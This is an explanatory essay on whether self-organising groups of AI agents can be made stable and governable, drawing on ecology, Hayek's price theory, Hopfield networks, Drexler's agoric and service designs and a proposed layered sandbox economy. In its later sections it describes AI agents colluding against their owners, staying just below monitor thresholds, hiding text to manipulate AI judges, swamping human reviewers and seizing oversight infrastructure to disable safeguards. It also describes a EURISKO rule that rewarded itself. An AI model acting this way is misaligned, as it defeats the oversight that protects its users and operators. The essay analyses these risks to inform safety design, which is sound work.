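# Self-organising groups of AI systems and whether they can be made safe and governable

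## How ecosystems, markets and brains stay stable without a controller

Self-organisation is the rise of an overall pattern from local interactions, with no part directing the whole. For example, a footpath can form across a lawn without anyone planning it, because each walker follows the ground that earlier walkers have flattened. Ecosystems, markets and brains are much larger examples. No animal manages the number of fish in a lake, no trader balances the world's supply of tin against its uses, and no single neuron holds a memory, yet fish stocks, tin supplies and memories often survive considerable disturbance. Some researchers have asked whether AI developers could achieve similar stability by building many limited systems that check and correct one another, instead of one powerful system under one overseer.

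The question was mostly speculative while an AI program answered one request from one person and then stopped. It became practical once developers began to run *agents* in large numbers. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step; a program that searches for flights, compares them and pays for one on a traveller's behalf is an agent. Several agents that affect one another form an *agent group*, whether or not anyone designed them to, as when the booking agents of a thousand travellers compete for the same seats. (Training a single model across many data centres is a different matter, since that spreads out the computing but still produces one system.)

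*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. A booking agent that buys the cheapest ticket when its owner wanted the quickest journey is slightly misaligned. Developers can check agents for such faults one at a time, but a group may also go wrong in ways that no inspection of its members would reveal. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) describes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, which cannot be understood by examining their components in isolation and in which interventions often have unintended side effects.

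Researchers draw opposite lessons from this. Some see ecosystems and markets as a pattern for building or governing advanced AI. Others expect interaction among agents to be a main source of danger, or expect one agent to displace the rest. They disagree about whether more agents and more links make a system more stable, whether a group of safe agents is itself safe, whether groups of agents can police themselves, and whether many agents will outperform one for long.

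### Feedback and attractors

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows alone. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) gives water as an example. Water molecules are simple, but a large collection of them is wet, flows and freezes, which nobody could intuit from a single molecule.

Much emergent behaviour comes from *feedback*, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Negative feedback dampens a change. For example, a long queue at a shop puts off new customers, so the queue stops growing. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw. Neither term implies that the effect is good or bad. Negative feedback that arrives late can make a system swing more wildly, and positive feedback can hold something useful in place.

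An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system moves to that attractor. For the marble, this is the inside of the bowl up to the rim. If a second bowl stands beside the first, a hard enough push sends the marble over the rim and into the second bowl, where it stays after the push ends. An attractor that is a repeating cycle is called a limit cycle. The mathematics of attractors describes how fast a system returns and from how far away it can return. Real systems are noisy, as Khona and Fiete point out, so they hover around an attractor without resting on it, and over a long enough time noise alone can carry them out of its basin.

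### Predators and prey

When prey multiply, their predators eat well and breed. The extra predators reduce the prey population, then decline themselves as food runs short, and the prey recover. This negative feedback can allow both species to coexist, even if their numbers keep rising and falling.

Delay can undermine this stability. Predators take time to breed, so their current number reflects past food supply. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) describes an early model in which the number of predators in each generation depends on how many prey the previous generation caught. As a result, there are too many predators when prey are already declining and too few when prey are increasing, and the swings grow until one species dies out.

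In a more realistic simulation that Holling built with a colleague, predator and prey could survive the delay because the predators hunted inefficiently. Some prey were easier to attack than others. When predators were plentiful, they concentrated on the easy victims, so more of the remaining prey escaped than if encounters had been random. The prey also failed to reproduce below a certain density. Together these features produced a basin of attraction, a range of starting populations from which the two species settled into balance. If they started outside that range, the swings carried the prey below the minimum density and they died out.

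Feedback can also change sign as a population grows. Each predator can eat only so much, so once all the predators are full and their number has stopped growing, any further increase in prey lowers the share they kill, and the prey increase even faster.

For decades it was unclear whether predator–prey cycles could sustain themselves outside mathematical models, because pairs of species in closed laboratory vessels tended to die out or stop cycling. In *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) kept microscopic animals called rotifers together with the green algae they eat. One pair cycled more than 50 times in just over a year, or about 300 generations of the predator. Across five trials with the same two species, a cycle took 6.7 days on average, and the rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae. For 34%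 of the time, both populations kept rising and falling but lost their regular timing relative to each other, then regained it without intervention. A system with an attractor, a pattern it tends to return to after a disturbance, should behave this way under noise, and the team's mathematical model showed similar breaks once they added randomness.

The experimenters did, however, keep conditions in the vessel constant and supply a steady inflow of nutrients. When they flushed the vessel with fresh liquid at a faster rate, the cycling stopped. An attractor exists only within a range of conditions, so a system can lose it when those conditions change, even if nobody touches the animals.

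### Prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) treated the market as a way to use knowledge that no one person has. He argued that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner had all the facts about resources and wants, but those facts are scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock, and a shipper of a steamer about to sail half empty. Statistics do not solve the problem, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions, and he thought that prices let them fit those decisions to the rest of the economy.

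In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. The price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know which of these happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so their users economise too. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes' own substitutes and to everything made from tin. Tens of thousands of people change what they do "without an order being issued", and hardly any of them know the cause.

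The price of tin has to move to keep the amount people try to use roughly in line with the amount available. When tin is scarce, its price rises, people use less, and the scarcity eases, which is negative feedback again. Hayek thought an economy has too few elements for its totals to stay stable merely because random changes cancel out. In his view, goods keep flowing because people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

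Hayek acknowledged that prices do this job less well as they grow more rigid, and that the adjustments are probably never perfect. His essay uses an argument and an illustration to explain how prices can coordinate strangers, but it does not measure how reliably they do so. The tin example also assumes that buyers respond to a higher price by buying less. Speculators who expect a rising price to rise further will buy more, which creates positive feedback and a bubble. The price of tin also may not reflect harm to people outside the trade, such as those who live downstream of the mine, so a market can balance supply and demand very well without reducing that harm.

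### A pattern of brain activity

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind after the sight or sound that supplied it has gone. A single neuron usually retains the effect of an input for only 10 to 100 milliseconds, but Khona and Fiete put the span for circuits of neurons at 1 to 100 seconds. Circuits retain it longer because of positive feedback, in which the neurons in a pattern excite one another and offset the natural decay of their activity. These neurons also inhibit those outside the pattern, which stops the excitation from spreading through the whole circuit.

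*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), by the physicist John Hopfield, gave this idea its best-known mathematical form. In Hopfield's model, each memory is an attractor of a network of simple units. A large enough fragment of a memory puts the network in that memory's basin, and the network then moves to the complete memory. The network restores memories well when it stores few patterns for its size, but less well as more are added.

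In experiments, researchers trained mice to wait for about a second between a cue and one of two responses. During the wait, activity in a brain region that prepares movement moved towards one of two end states. Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares this to a ball falling into one of two valleys. Recordings from inside individual cells showed no slowing of the cells' own dynamics, which suggests that the memory depended on connections between neurons. When the researchers disturbed the activity, it either recovered or jumped to the other end state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong movement.

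Khona and Fiete find the strongest evidence in the cells that track which way an animal's head is facing. In mammals this circuit has several thousand neurons, but its activity stays on a simple ring of states, one for each direction. The activity returns to the ring after natural disturbances and stays on the same ring during dreaming sleep, when the animal is not turning its head.

Every point on the ring is equally stable, so the circuit corrects noise that pushes activity off the ring but not noise that pushes it along the ring. The remembered direction therefore drifts, and the error builds up with time, as *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory* explains for memories of colour and orientation. The drift is slower in larger circuits because the independent noise of many neurons partly averages out. A small number of separate attractors would resist drift better but could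 store only a few distinct values, which may be too few to explain human memory. Brennan and Proekt (2023), in *Attractor dynamics with activity-dependent plasticity capture human working memory across time scales*, found that separate attractors could approximate human performance at one delay but not across several. After longer delays, people's answers contained more information than such a model could store, and the model fitted only when its connections also changed with use. Attractors therefore seem to explain only part of how human memory lasts.

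### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on these systems use "stable" for at least three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

*Recovery* is a system's return to the same state after a small shock. Holling reserved the word "stability" for this, and considered a system more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. Using the word in the same sense, the ecologist Robert May showed that randomly assembled complex systems tend to be less stable than simple ones.

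*Persistence* is continued functioning after a large shock, perhaps in an altered condition. Holling called it resilience, by which he meant the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships between the parts. He proposed two ways to measure it. One is the size of the basin, which affects whether a chance change in population numbers will carry the system out. The other is the height of the lowest point on the rim, which indicates how far the underlying forces must shift before the basin can no longer hold the system. Ecologists later called recovery "engineering resilience" and persistence "ecological resilience".

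*Constancy* is merely not changing. It may mean that a system corrects shocks well, or only that no serious shock has come.

Holling's main example of the difference between recovery and persistence is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. Its natural enemies keep it very rare for long periods. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, the budworm multiplies beyond their control and kills so many trees that its own population collapses. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is very unstable if judged by recovery, yet the whole community persists because of these fluctuations. The outbreaks keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and young fir then grows up to feed later generations of budworm.

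The trout of Lake Michigan had the opposite combination. From 1898 to 1940 the yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds. It rose noticeably for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The immediate trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes by canal and was still scarce at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing had reduced the population's capacity to absorb a shock without obviously affecting the catch, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. He concluded from cases like this that populations in harsh, variable climates tend to fluctuate widely and survive extremes, while those in mild climates keep steadier numbers and cope badly with the unexpected. By the same reasoning, an agent group's long record of stability in sheltered conditions is weak evidence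 that it would withstand a serious shock.

A stable state also need not be a good one. Heavy fishing in the 1920s left few herring in Lake Erie, and they stayed scarce after fishing eased, as if the population had settled into a second, lower stable state. On cattle ranges in the western United States, shrubs and trees that had displaced the grass remained even after ranchers removed the cattle, and only clearing them could bring the grass back. Feedback returns a system to its usual state whether or not anyone wants that state. A group of agents that had settled into overcharging its customers could return to doing so after every small correction.

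## The case for many limited AI services in a regulated market

Some researchers propose having many limited AI services trade in a regulated market, to keep agents from settling into habits such as overcharging. The market's rules would reward agents for serving their customers and penalise them for cheating. The researchers would also control what passes between the market and the outside world.

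### Programs that pay one another

An early version of this proposal appeared in 1988, when Mark Miller of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and Eric Drexler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in a set of companion papers that programs should buy and sell computing resources. They called such systems *agoric*, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. *Markets and Computation* describes a design in which memory and processor time have owners, and no program can read or alter another's contents directly. Each program pays for what it uses and passes the cost on to its customers, sometimes adding a royalty for its author, so the person who wanted the result ends up paying for everything that went into it.

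The reasoning follows Hayek's. Computers were becoming so varied and so closely linked that an operating system with fixed rules would waste much of their capacity, because knowledge of what each task needed was spread among thousands of programmers. Prices would let each program decide for itself how to use resources. For example, a program that has computed an answer others may request again can rent memory to store it, or discard it and redo the work each time. If the program expects five requests an hour and the work costs 1 each time, storage is worthwhile as long as the rent stays below 5 an hour. If other programs bid the rent up to 6, the program discards the answer and frees the memory for a more valuable use. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, designed market mechanisms for two routine jobs of an operating system, using an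 auction to allocate processor time and decentralised negotiations to manage storage.

Simple programs lack a human trader's judgement, but *Markets and Computation* cites evidence that traders can manage with little of it. In some laboratory auctions, people traded abstract tokens and could communicate only through bids and acceptances. They knew nothing of one another's preferences, yet prices quickly reached the level that is optimal in economic theory. Another researcher ran similar auctions among software traders with simple decision rules and found comparable efficiency. Because nobody in these auctions has to judge the quality of the goods, they are weaker evidence for a market in legal advice or scientific analysis, where a buyer may not recognise bad work until long afterwards.

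Miller and Drexler expected small programs to form firms rather than trade everything, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Advertising, bargaining and accounting all have a cost, and for a very small job they would cost more than the job itself. Human firms exist partly for this reason, since a manager can give an instruction without negotiating a contract.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) explained why they preferred markets to ecosystems as a model. Species in an ecosystem mostly meet as predator and prey or as rivals, which leads to wasteful arms races. Trees, for example, grow huge trunks to intercept their neighbours' light. In an idealised market nobody can take goods by force, so each participant has to offer something that another wants. Human societies enforce the rule against theft imperfectly, by catching and punishing thieves, but a software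 designer can make theft impossible by denying programs access to one another's memory.

Miller and Drexler also saw money as a defence against programs that reward themselves. EURISKO, an AI program of the time, contained many rules of thumb that competed for computing time according to how "interesting" other rules rated them. One rule reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. EURISKO's designer limited the problem by adjusting rules by hand and protecting some of them from change. Miller and Drexler instead proposed a currency that no rule could create. Rules that did nothing except rate one another highly would then run out of money, because a group can increase its total funds only if someone outside it pays. This stops agents from inventing their own rewards, but a group could still earn money by deceiving an outside customer.

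Miller and Drexler left open the problems of fraud, monopoly, economy-wide booms and slumps, and public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Since theory could not settle how severe these problems would be, they suggested building markets without special protections and observing the results. That was reasonable for an experiment inside a computer in 1988, but would be much riskier with agents that hold real money. Miller and Drexler also wanted to make software more capable and gave little attention to keeping it under control. They wanted successful programs to buy more processing power and copy themselves, which later designers of agent markets treat as a warning sign.

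### Broad ability without one broad agent

Three decades later, Drexler applied similar ideas to the future of AI. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had usually pictured a single rational agent pursuing its goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) traced this picture to idealised models of human decision-makers and proposed starting instead from how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do.

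In a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) set out the alternative step by step. AI systems come from research and development. They provide services by performing tasks, and in time they could automate the tasks that people do now. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as proposing and testing designs, so AI can automate those as well. Better research tools then help to produce still better ones. This process leads to AI services for the full range of tasks, including developing new services.

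Drexler called the result *comprehensive AI services*. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, automated developers produce it. The general ability comes from being able to develop new services, so no single agent needs to have every skill or keep its own goals from one job to the next.

Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It may far outperform any human at that task. For example, a service that designs turbine blades might receive a specification and a computing budget, return a design by Friday and stop. Engineers could build and test it separately from the service that checks the blade for cracks, and replace either one without rebuilding the other. The scheme still includes agents. *Comprehensive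 AI Services*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Drexler describing them as one class of service-providing product rather than a "necessary engine of progress".

If the argument is right, people could obtain broad ability without building one broad agent, but they might still build one. Someone who wants software to make money by any legal means, with hardly any supervision, has a reason to prefer an agent with an open-ended goal. It is also unclear how far hard problems can be divided into bounded tasks. A service that had to plan a ten-year research programme and revise it as results came in might need most of the abilities of a general agent, and its developers would then face the usual alignment problem with that service.

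In later work, Drexler argued that people should entrust large undertakings to "open agencies" instead of opaque, unitary agents. An open agency combines human guidance with AI systems that handle planning and implementation. In a bridge project, several systems could draft competing plans, others could look for faults in them, engineers could choose one, and further systems could order materials and schedule the work. Drexler expected such an arrangement to tolerate faults relatively well. One bad draft would do little harm if the checking systems or the engineers rejected it.

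*Role Architectures* applies the idea to large language models, the text-based systems behind most current agents. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it. A model in a fixed role receives designated inputs, can take only a limited set of actions and works in separate episodes, so its developers need to ensure only that it is useful and avoids unacceptable behaviour in that role. This standard is easier to meet, as long as the limits hold. If an agent reads arbitrary web pages and runs its own code, its role is fixed only in name, because its inputs and actions are nearly as varied as the chatbot's.

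### Sandbox economies

By 2025 developers were building agents for many kinds of work, along with shared standards that let one company's agents deal with another's. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), by a team mostly at the AI developer Google DeepMind, concluded that an economy of agents was forming whether or not anyone designed it. The paper analysed it as a *sandbox economy*, which in the strict sense is a bounded market where agents trade services under set rules, with controlled links to the outside. It also applied the term to markets with no effective boundary, to compare the two kinds.

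They classified these economies by origin and by permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa. A laboratory that lets agents trade with play money has an intentional and nearly impermeable economy. If it lets them spend real money on computing time, the economy is still intentional but much more permeable. When millions of people let assistants shop and bargain for them online, the resulting economy is spontaneous and permeable, and the agents are in effect taking part in the ordinary economy. A spontaneous economy could also be fairly impermeable if agents and people found it difficult to do business with each other.

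Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous, highly permeable economy unless something changes. In such an economy, a crash among agents could spread to human businesses before anyone had time to react. No single company or government can decide how permeable the economy is, because that depends on everyone's choices. A firm that keeps its agents behind a barrier may lose business to firms that do not.

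In one of the team's examples of how agents might trade in a well-designed market, two travellers want the same accommodation on the same date. One traveller's AI assistant gives way, and the other's pays it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way can later spend this money on a request that matters more to its owner. A separate currency could also act as a buffer between the agents' market and the wider economy, since regulators could supervise the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. The team do not recommend closing the market off completely, because agents that could not affect the outside world would be useless to their owners.

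Bargaining of this kind may favour people with better agents, since early studies found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. As a partial remedy, the team suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, an idea taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his fairness test if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. The team acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equally skilled at bidding.

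### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, much of the same team turned from trade to the safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Most alignment methods assume that AGI will first appear as one system, which its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked what would follow if it first appeared as *patchwork AGI*, a network of complementary agents that is generally capable although none of its members is.

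In one example, no single agent can produce a financial report. A coordinating agent has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures, and a third write and run code to analyse the trend, then combines the results. With enough specialists and a good way to find them, a network might handle most kinds of intellectual work. Cost is one reason to expect this, since businesses gain little by paying for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist is good enough. This forecast depends on networks of specialists keeping some advantage over a single strong model.

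Patchwork AGI could arrive without anyone noticing. Abilities might build up gradually as people added agents, or jump when someone introduced a better coordinator. No developer would have set out to build the whole system, so perhaps nobody would be testing it. The team therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but no member can complete alone, and looking for clusters of agents that stay in close contact. They also allow for a weaker version of patchwork AGI, in which agents set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical jobs.

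### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards to contain these risks. The outermost is regulation. Inside it, overseers monitor the market, the market's rules shape how agents deal with one another, and each agent must meet safety standards before it may trade.

They use several layers because they expect every individual measure to fail sometimes. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past them all. If the same weakness defeats every layer, one in ten gets through. Their confidence therefore depends on failures being largely uncorrelated, which may be hard to achieve if the traders, monitors and judges all run on copies of one model.

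The market's rules include *insulation*, which limits how far problems can spread. Agents get outside information through approved channels, and a person checks consequential actions, such as a payment to a real bank account, before they take effect. These controls also make it harder for outsiders to manipulate the agents.

*Identity* rules prevent owners from escaping responsibility for their agents. Each agent has a cryptographic identifier that others cannot forge, and a central directory links it to a legally verified owner. The same owner is linked to any agents that this agent helps to create. Without such a rule, someone could also invent thousands of agents and use them to claim thousands of shares of a common resource. In earlier work on agent economies, Tomašev and colleagues suggest guarding against this by requiring proof that a distinct human stands behind certain accounts.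 People who know each other could vouch for one another, or a device could scan each person's iris.

*Reputation* discourages repeated cheating. A marketplace might sign a digital certificate each time a seller completes a job, and a later buyer could verify the signature, though the certificate is only as trustworthy as the marketplace that issued it. *Markets and Computation* had already pointed out that if reputations record only bad conduct, a cheat can escape a bad one by taking a new name. A record of good work avoids this problem as long as nobody can steal another agent's name, but newcomers have no record to show.

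A *bond* is money that an agent deposits before it takes on important work. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance fund. Bonds help newcomers. They also deter a single large fraud, because an agent that intends to cheat once and leave has little use for a good reputation but could still lose its deposit.

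*Fees for harm to others* deal with damage that buyer and seller would both ignore, like the mine's pollution in the market for tin. In the team's example, many agents search a shared database. Near-duplicates make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so an agent pays a high fee to add material that overlaps 95% with what is already there, and a low fee to add material that is new and verifiable. A very small charge on every message could discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. Setting the right fee takes judgement, since duplicates are sometimes useful as backups.

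A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a danger measure passes a threshold. Stock exchanges already use them. It is meant to stop a rapid chain reaction that people have not yet had time to understand. The trigger might be a surge in transactions, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power. The response could start with higher charges or speed limits for a few agents and go as far as a pause in all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

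Further rules divide the market into compartments. An agent that runs code, for instance, could call one that holds private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. If a group's abilities rose suddenly, or an agent began creating new agents very quickly, the market could quarantine the agents involved and cap their resources.

The remaining layers cover what trading rules cannot. Before entering the market, each agent has to show that it resists hostile messages and stops when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping an agent includes tracing and stopping any work it has passed to others. Monitors search the transaction record for signs of collusion, meaning cooperation among agents against the interests or instructions of the people they serve. Some of the monitors' thresholds stay secret because agents could otherwise keep their activity just below them. Regulators could hold a group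 of agents liable as a single body, much like a company, and insurers could charge riskier agents more or refuse to cover them.

### How large a bond has to be

Tomašev and colleagues do not say how much money an agent should deposit, but simple arithmetic shows what the amount depends on. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating, keeps the gain whatever happens, and loses its bond if overseers catch it, which they do one time in five. If it cheats on five jobs, it gains 500 and on average loses one bond. The bond must therefore exceed 500 to deter it. In general,

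bond > gain from cheating ÷ probability of detection.

Now suppose agents learn to disguise their cheating, so that overseers miss nine in ten of the cases they used to catch. The probability of detection falls from one in five to one in fifty, and the bond must exceed 5,000 to deter cheating. If the bond stays at 500, an agent that cheats can expect to lose only 10 per job in forfeited bonds, leaving a net gain of 90. Also taking back the gain from agents that overseers catch would lower the minimum bond only from 500 to 400 when the probability of detection is one in five, and from 5,000 to 4,900 when it is one in fifty.

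Large bonds also burden honest agents. If agents must borrow the money at 10% a year and each job ties it up for a week, a bond of 500 costs about 1 per job, and a bond of 5,000 costs nearly 10. Small operators may be unable to borrow that much.

False convictions raise the bond needed to deter cheating. Suppose overseers wrongly convict an honest agent on one job in a hundred. Honest agents can then lose their bonds too, so the deterrent depends on how much more likely a cheat is to lose its bond. If overseers catch one cheat in five, the minimum bond rises only slightly, from 500 to about 526. If they catch one in fifty, it doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, and an honest agent would expect to lose 100 per job to wrongful convictions, as much as a cheat gains by cheating. Unless its work paid very well, the honest agent would leave the market. A larger bond can make up for somewhat unreliable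 detection, but it becomes impractical when overseers can barely tell cheats from honest agents.

The calculation also assumes that an agent, or the owner who instructs it, weighs the expected gain against the expected loss. A bond does not deter an agent that has misunderstood its task or been taken over by a hostile message, although it gives the owner a reason to prevent such failures. A bond large enough to deter cheating also may not cover the damage. An agent that earns 100 by leaking a hospital's records could cause far more than 5,000 in damage.

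### Difficulties and proposed answers

Tomašev and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their own proposal, the most basic of which they call the leakage problem. A market of agents is valuable because it affects the real world, but anything that lets it do so can also let it cause harm. They do not claim to know the right balance between value and risk, and recommend testing different market designs, starting with narrow uses that people can easily control.

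Human approval at those channels may not keep up. If agents take 100,000 actions an hour and 1% need approval, people have to make 1,000 decisions an hour. At two minutes each, this takes 34 reviewers working without a break. If the market grew a hundredfold, it would take more than 3,300. Capable agents might also manipulate or deliberately swamp the reviewers. The team would use automated monitors to help people check more, and perhaps weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, though they say this needs more research as the stronger systems approach AGI.

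A *smart contract*, a program that releases payment once certain conditions hold, can confirm that a report has arrived but cannot assess its quality, so the proposal relies on AI judges to pass or fail the work. A dishonest agent might hide text in its report that manipulates the judge into passing it. To reduce this risk, the proposal calls for independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. Even so, a trick that works on one judge may work on every copy of it, which would lower detection rates across the market at the same time.

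Competition could also drive out the safer agents. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers who cannot see the benefit will choose cheaper rivals. The team propose safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. This may work when an unsafe agent would mainly harm its own customer. When the harm falls on strangers, the customer has little reason to pay more, so the market would need a fee or an entry requirement that applies to every agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) claims that building the checks into the platform removes the disadvantage. It is a working paper from the foundation behind one such platform, and it illustrates the claim with a design study that has not been peer reviewed.

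### Whether a group is easier to govern than one mind

Despite these difficulties, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. A single system reasons out of sight, inside the model, whereas agents in a market have to exchange messages, services and payments, which overseers can record and regulate.

Dividing work among several agents exposes some steps that would otherwise stay hidden. When one agent gathers data, another analyses it and a third makes a payment, an overseer can inspect what passes between them. The overseer can also act against part of the group, for example by blocking one account or raising one agent's fees, while the rest continue to work. By contrast, a fault in a single general system may force its operators to shut down the whole system.

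However, a record of every message helps only if someone can interpret it. Miller and Drexler recognised in 1988 that programs would develop many specialised languages to deal with each other, and that in general nobody would understand them all. A central fraud inspector would need to know what each promise meant and what would break it. Some collusion also involves no messages. Tomašev and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market, so the log would show only ordinary sales.

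The comparison with a single mind also somewhat understates how well a single mind can be monitored, since its operators can log its purchases, messages and use of tools too. The inner workings of each agent in a market are as hard to read as those of any similar model, so the proposal requires developers to align every agent separately, even with the market's controls in place.

Visibility depends above all on the sandbox. Someone has to run the directory, keep the logs and guard the gates, and agents must have no easy way around them. In the spontaneous, permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect by default, agents would belong to many owners, and perhaps nobody would see the whole system. A well-built sandbox would largely solve this, but its central parts would become an attractive target. A powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of them and disable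 the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues say that those who run the infrastructure must remain accountable and incorruptible, but do not settle how to ensure this.

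## The case for systems that return to a safe state by themselves

A sandbox economy depends on trustworthy people to run it. Some researchers hope to rely less on such overseers by making safe behaviour an attractor, a state the system returns to after drifting away from it. If this worked, a booking agent that began to hide fees from its owner would stop even if nobody had noticed.

This idea is attractive because developers would not have to specify safe behaviour exactly. They would only have to get close enough for the system to correct the remaining error. This works only if the basin, the range of states from which the system returns to the same stable state, is wide enough to contain the mistakes they are likely to make, and if that stable state is the one they want. A simple model of memory shows why a system that repairs itself well may still settle in the wrong state.

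### The Hopfield network

Hopfield's 1982 network stores each memory as an attractor and is simple enough to work through by hand. Each of its units has the value +1 or −1. Every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. A positive weight favours equal values and a negative weight favours opposite ones.

The units update one at a time. To update unit i, the network multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between that unit and i, adds up the results, and gives unit i the sign of the total:

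xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

If the total is exactly zero, the unit keeps its value.

Every state of the network also has an *energy*, which measures how badly the units' values clash with the weights:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The sum counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that. A pair lowers the energy if its values fit its weight and raises it if they clash. Whenever an update flips a unit, the energy falls by twice the size of that unit's total. Because the network has a finite number of states, the energy cannot keep falling, and the network must settle in a state that no single update can change. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes this as a kind of descent on an energy landscape and lists uses of the model well beyond memory, including explaining how cells settle into different types.

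To store a pattern, a designer sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in the pattern, divided by the number of units. For the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the weight is +¼ between the first two units and between the last two, and −¼ for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern, the product of each pair's values has the same sign as the pair's weight, so each of the six pairs contributes −¼ and the energy is −1.5.

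Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, +1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include the first unit clash and contribute +¼ each. The other three still contribute −¼ each, so the energy rises to 0. When the first unit updates, its total is

(¼)(+1) + (−¼)(−1) + (−¼)(−1) = ¾.

The total is positive, so the unit returns to +1 and the energy falls back to −1.5. If one of the other units had updated first, it would have kept its value, and the error would have remained until the first unit updated. The network repairs the pattern without a supervisor or a separate copy to check against.

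The mirror image, (−1, −1, +1, +1), is just as stable. Reversing every unit leaves the product of each pair unchanged, so its energy is also −1.5. The sixteen possible states divide evenly between the two patterns:

| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | Stored pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Stored pattern |
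| 2 | 6 | +0.5 | Either, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | Mirror image |

If the stored pattern stands for safe behaviour, a network with three wrong units will flip the only one that is right, leaving every unit wrong. Someone who tested the network by flipping one unit at a time would see it repair itself perfectly in both the stored pattern and the all-wrong one, and could not tell from this which was safe.

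A designer can favour the stored pattern by adding a constant push to each unit's total, in the direction of its stored value. A push of ½ lowers the energy of the stored pattern to −3.5 and raises that of the mirror image to +0.5. The mirror image is still stable because the other units pull each unit towards it with a strength of ¾. Removing this unwanted attractor takes a push of more than ¾, and the designer has to know beforehand which pattern is correct.

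The proof that the network stops changing also requires the weight between any two units to be the same in both directions. If one unit copies its neighbour while the neighbour does the opposite of what the unit does, both will keep switching forever. Agents seldom influence one another equally, so the proof does not apply to groups of agents.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that could change its own connections when they failed to keep it stable, whereas the weights in a Hopfield network stay fixed while it repairs a pattern. Each of the homeostat's four identical units had a pivoting magnet whose position determined the unit's electrical output, and all four outputs acted on every magnet. Depending on the connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or pushed one another to the end of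 their range.

When a magnet moved beyond set limits, a switch changed its unit to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. The four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings, and the switches kept moving until one held all four magnets within their limits. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby described how the machine could recover even after he reversed one of its connections, which turned negative feedback into positive. He called this ability *ultrastability*. Ordinary feedback corrects small disturbances, and a slower process replaces that feedback when it stops working.

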